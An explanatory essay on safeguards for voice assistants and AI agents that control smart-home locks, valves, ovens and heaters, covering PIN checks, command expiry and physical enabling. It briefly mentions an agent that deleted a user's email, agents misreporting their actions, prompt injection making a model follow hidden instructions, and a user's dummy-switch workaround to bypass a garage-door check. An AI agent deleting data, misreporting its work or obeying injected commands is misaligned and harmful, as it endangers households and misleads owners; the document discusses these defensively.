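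### Who may unlock a door

Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for device makers, sets stricter rules for unlocking a door than for locking it. To get a lock certified, its maker must have Google's older voice assistant ask for a PIN before unlocking the door. The same rule covers opening a garage, gate or window, turning off a camera and disarming an alarm. Before locking a door, the assistant needs to ask for at most a yes or no.

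A PIN limits who can give a command, whereas anyone can answer "Are you sure?" iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication* said Apple's first HomePod speaker needed a check because it couldn't tell voices apart, so a thief could have asked it from outside to unlock the door. In the cost model, a PIN mainly lowers p, the chance that a command is wrong, by excluding people who have no right to give it. It has much less effect on q, the share of wrong commands that a question catches, because an owner who names the wrong door will still give the correct PIN and unlock that door.

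Amazon's Alexa assistant can't unlock a door until the owner enables the feature in the Alexa app, according to developer instructions that Amazon last revised on September 30, 2026. When the feature launched, Consumer Reports found that to enable it, owners had to re-enter their account's email address and password and choose a PIN, which they then had to speak each time they unlocked the door. The lock maker Schlage (2023) told customers that after three wrong PINs, Alexa disables voice unlocking until someone turns it back on in the app. Three guesses at a random four-digit PIN have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of success.

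Apple uses the iPhone as the credential for unlocking a door with Siri. The owner has to unlock the phone before asking, according to Apple's *Control your home with Siri* and eufy's *Apple Home Feature Guide*. eufy, a lock maker, adds that customers can't unlock its locks by speaking to a HomePod.

Google's Gemini phone app won't unlock a door or complete any security action that needs a PIN, according to Google's current help page. This continues limits that Google set in 2024. Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, took those limits as a sign that Google had given some thought to *prompt injection*, in which an AI model reads text containing hidden instructions and follows them. Refusing these actions is a strong defence because a model that follows hidden instructions still has no way to send the unlock command.

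It is less clear whether Google's home speakers can unlock doors by voice. The lock maker Nuki tells customers that voice locking and unlocking don't currently work, and blames the switch to Gemini and the PIN restriction. Yale's *Integrating with Google Home* still describes the assistant asking for a PIN and then opening the lock. They could both be right, since some homes still have the older assistant. A household that moves to Gemini can't go back, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. The rules may also change soon, since *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026) lists keyless entry among the November updates.

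### Refusals outside the model

Owners who connect other agents to their homes have to build such limits themselves. In February 2026, Windley's *Childproofing the Control Plane* sketched a way to do this for OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. The agent proposes a command, and a separate program checks it against fixed rules before it reaches the house. One rule forbids unlocking doors, whatever the prompt. Another lets the agent change the bedroom temperature only when the owner is home, between 6 p.m. and midnight.

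Windley also forbids the agent from disabling automations or changing a lock's default settings. Without this rule, an agent that couldn't unlock the door might alter the routine that normally keeps it locked. He had not yet connected the parts, so the sketch doesn't show how often the rules would block useful actions.

His example of a useful request is "Let the delivery person in". The agent would need to know which door to open and for how long, and a flat ban avoids these questions but also blocks the request.

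Routines raise a related problem because they can run while the person who set them up is asleep or away. Google's *Blocked actions in automations on iOS* lists unlocking a door among the actions that iPhone app developers can't put into an automation. Schlage, by contrast, told customers in 2023 that an Alexa routine could include unlocking.

### Relocking after a set time

Many smart locks limit how long a door stays unlocked by relocking automatically after a delay the owner chooses. *Matter*, a standard that lets home devices from different manufacturers work together, also has an unlock command with a time limit. An agent can request 30 seconds of access, and the door then relocks without a second command.

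Suppose a stranger tries the door handle once a month on average, at random times. If a faulty routine leaves the door unlocked for eight hours, the chance that someone tries it in that time is about 1.1%. If the door relocks automatically after 30 seconds, the chance is about one in 86,000. A faster "Undo" button could not reduce the risk nearly as much, because it works only if someone notices the fault.

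It doesn't stop a stranger who is already on the doorstep, and it doesn't help with a door left ajar unless the lock has a sensor that detects the open door and warns someone. Locks can also jam, so Amazon's instructions include a separate "jammed" status. A lock that needs more than five seconds has to send a second reply when it finishes, so that the first reply isn't mistaken for success.

Automatic relocking can lock out a resident who steps outside for a parcel without a phone or key, perhaps leaving a small child inside. A longer delay makes this rarer but gives strangers more time to enter. An outside keypad is a better solution because it lets the resident back in without keeping the door unlocked for longer.

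### Commands that expire

A command can also arrive too late. Suppose an attacker blocks the radio message "unlock" as the owner comes home, stores it, and releases it after midnight. Matter guards against this by requiring a *timed* exchange for locking and unlocking:

1. The controller, such as a phone or a smart speaker, tells the lock that a command will follow within a stated time, for example two seconds.
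2. The lock replies and starts its own timer.
3. The controller sends the unlock command.
4. The lock obeys only if the timer is still running.

An attacker gains nothing by holding back the third message for an hour, because the lock rejects it. Holding back the first message doesn't work either, because the controller sends the command only after the lock replies.

However, the timer starts when the exchange starts, not when the owner makes the request. If an agent queues the request for an hour before starting the exchange, the lock will still accept it. The agent's software therefore needs to attach its own expiry time to the owner's original request.

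Electric utilities have long used a stricter procedure called *select-before-operate*. To open a circuit breaker at a distant substation, an operator in a control room first selects it. The equipment at the substation checks that the breaker exists and is available, sends the selection back, and starts a timer. The control room compares the reply with the request and then sends the command to operate. If the command arrives after the timer runs out, or doesn't match the selection, the breaker stays as it was. Two widely used utility protocols, DNP3 and IEC 61850, support this procedure.

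When a selection's timer runs out, the permission to act expires and nothing moves, unlike a countdown with a cancel button, which acts unless someone stops it. A broken connection or an operator who has walked away therefore can't cause an action.

Select-before-operate mainly catches errors in communication, such as a garbled message that names breaker 21 instead of 12. It doesn't necessarily give anyone time to think, because software can send both messages within a fraction of a second. An operator who believes breaker 21 is the right one will select it and then operate it. The extra exchange also takes time, and over a slow link the selection may lapse, so that the operator has to start again during an emergency. Both protocols therefore offer a direct command that skips the selection step.

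Home agents could use the reply as well as the timer. Zhou and colleagues observed that agents sometimes misreport what they have done. If the lock itself returned "back door, currently locked", the program could show that reply to the owner before sending the second message, and an owner who wanted the front door could notice the error.

### Closing a valve and opening one

Some household leak detectors, including Moen's Flo, send an alert when water flows in a suspicious pattern and close the main valve if nobody responds. This countdown does end in an action, but closing the valve by mistake does less harm than leaving it open during a leak. At 15 litres a minute, a valve that closes after ten minutes without a response limits the spill to 150 litres, compared with 7,200 if the owner finds the leak after an eight-hour working day.

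Suppose a flood costs 5,000 and a needless shut-off costs 50, counting the interrupted shower and the walk to the valve. Closing the valve is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real leak is above about 1%. Reopening it without a check saves 50 but risks 5,000, so the owner should be at least 99% sure that nothing is still leaking.

Shutting off the water automatically can cause problems in some homes. A plumber has to connect any fire sprinklers upstream of the shut-off valve, or a false leak alarm could cut off water to the sprinklers. Someone who depends on running water for medical treatment at home may also need a way to override the shut-off quickly. Owners will probably disable a detector that often stops the washing machine halfway through.

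Reopening a valve is also riskier than closing it because the house can change while the supply is off. Someone may open a kitchen tap, get no water, and leave without closing it. If the owner later restores the supply by phone, the tap will run, and the sink can overflow if a plate is covering the drain. Shutting off the gas puts out any lit stove burner. If the burner has no device that shuts off its gas when the flame goes out, restoring the supply sends unburned gas into the kitchen.

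A British gas supplier can "arm" a smart meter remotely, for example after a customer has paid, but the gas stays off until somebody at the home presses a button. The meter then measures the flow and closes the valve again if gas is escaping when every appliance should be off.

Many Japanese gas meters, which shut off automatically after a strong earthquake, use a similar procedure. The resident turns off the gas appliances, presses a reset button on the meter and waits about three minutes while the meter checks for a leak.

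*Local enabling* means that a remote command has no effect without a physical act at the device. A person at a gas meter can smell gas and see whether a burner is on, which someone in a call centre cannot do. The meter's own test adds protection if the person presses the button without checking.

The drawback is that some people can't get to the meter. A wheelchair user may be unable to reach one in a cellar or a high cupboard, and a family away in January can't restore the heating before the pipes freeze. A second button inside the living space would solve the first problem and keep most of the protection. The absent family would need a neighbour with a key to restore the heating for them.

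Google also blocks iPhone automations from operating some smaller valves, such as those that fill a bath or run water from a connected tap. It blocks some commands that stop a device too, such as pausing a bath or switching off an air conditioner. Google doesn't explain these choices, but switching off the cooling could endanger a pet or a baby during a heatwave.

### Ovens that need somebody in the kitchen

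The international standards for household appliances, the IEC 60335 series, contain three general rules for remote operation:

- A person must set a control on the appliance to remote mode by hand, and the appliance must show that it is in that mode.
- Controls on the appliance take priority over remote commands.
- Someone must set how long the appliance will run before it starts, unless it stops by itself at the end of a cycle or can run continuously without danger.

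Appliances that people can operate remotely without creating a hazard don't need the manual step, so the standard leaves it to manufacturers to show which appliances qualify.

Many connected ovens have a button marked "Remote Enable" or "Remote Start" to meet the first rule. The cook puts in the food, closes the door and presses the button, and only then will the oven accept a remote command to heat. On many models, opening the door cancels the permission.

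That last detail deals with the plastic tray from the previous section. The oven can't recognise plastic, but it can detect that someone has opened the door since the owner enabled remote operation, so it withdraws the permission. The owner then has the nuisance of coming home to a cold oven, which an agent can't fix remotely.

In 2019, a few owners of the June countertop oven, which lacked such a step and could preheat from an app, found that their ovens had heated to around 400 degrees Fahrenheit during the night. The company attributed this to accidental taps in the app. A remote-enable button would have blocked those commands unless the owner had pressed it beforehand and left the oven ready.

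Time limits help less with ovens than with locks. Many North American ovens switch themselves off after 12 hours, which protects a family that leaves for a week with the oven on, but a tray can melt in minutes. Even 12 hours is too short for observant Jews who leave an oven on through the Sabbath, so manufacturers include a "Sabbath mode" that suspends the limit.

Portable heaters are a harder case because people move them. Many heater manuals carry a warning, drawn from the IEC rules for room heaters, against using a timer or remote-control system that switches the heater on automatically, since the heater may be covered or badly placed. An ordinary smart plug is such a device, and Google's help page lists outlets among the things Gemini can switch. A heater whose mechanical switch has been left on will start when the plug does, even if the manufacturer built safeguards into its app.

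Gemini can also switch on heaters directly. Google's help page warns about requests that could cause injury, which would include switching on a heater near a curtain, but a warning is a weak safeguard compared with the refusal Google applies to doors. Google is stricter with iPhone automations, which it blocks from switching on boilers, cooktops and electric blankets. One possible reason is that someone who asks for heat now is more likely to know the state of the room than someone who scheduled it days earlier, although the person asking now may also be away from home.

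In 2012, Panasonic dropped a feature for switching on an air conditioner by smartphone from outside the home because of Japan's appliance safety rules. The government relaxed the rules in 2013 for appliances that meet conditions such as staying safe when the connection fails.

Google's guide for device makers still requires its assistant, specifically in Japan, to get a yes or no before changing an air conditioner's temperature settings. Google gives no reason, though Japanese law is a plausible one. In a general example of such a question, the user asks only for heating mode and the assistant asks whether to set the heat to 28 degrees, a temperature the user didn't mention and may not want.

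American rules also address starts at the appliance itself. UL 858, the safety standard for household electric ranges, calls for two separate actions to switch on a surface element, such as pushing a knob in and then turning it. The recalls of ranges with front-mounted knobs suggest that a person's hip or a large dog can do both by bumping the knob, so a local action is a useful safeguard only if it is hard to perform by accident.

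### When the safeguard becomes a habit

People can learn to enter a PIN as automatically as they click "Okay". According to *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*, a user can tell Alexa to unlock the door "with 1-2-3-4" in a single sentence, so no question interrupts them. The PIN still stops a stranger who doesn't know it, but a stranger could overhear it. Schlage advises changing the PIN regularly.

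The same thing can happen at the oven, where someone who presses "Remote Enable" every morning on the way out will soon stop looking inside first. The door sensor, a relocking timer, a gas meter's leak test and a lock that rejects late commands all keep working because they don't depend on anyone's attention. A manufacturer that expects habituation should put most of the protection in safeguards like these, and use the press or the PIN to establish that a particular person is present.

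Strict checks also tempt people to evade them. In *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry* (2025), an Apple customer tired of unlocking an iPhone to open the garage asked about "dummy switches". The user creates a pretend switch, which Siri will operate freely, and an automation that opens the garage when the switch turns on. If this worked, anyone who could ask Siri to turn on the switch could open the garage, and the owner would have less protection than a spoken PIN gives.

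In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, ElPell describes opening the garage by speaking to a watch while cycling home. This stopped working when Gemini replaced the older assistant. Joe, in *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, used to unlock his door from the car with a PIN. He turned to automatic unlocking by location, which he found unreliable and which may well be less safe, because it opens the door without asking anyone. Another owner, in *Siri fails to control Schlage Encode Plus when iPhone locked* (2026), had allowed Siri on the lock screen but still couldn't operate the lock.

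These few complaints come from people annoyed enough to write, so they don't show how common the problem is. Most of them can stop and take out a phone. Someone who uses voice control because they can't hold a phone can't do that, and a person whose speech an assistant often misunderstands may use up three PIN attempts even when they say the PIN correctly.

Google's guide describes an option that would suit some of them. A device maker can have the assistant skip the challenge when an electronic key fob is near the door. Someone with the fob on their wheelchair could then open the door without clear speech or a free hand. Like an ordinary key, the fob would also let in anyone who stole it.
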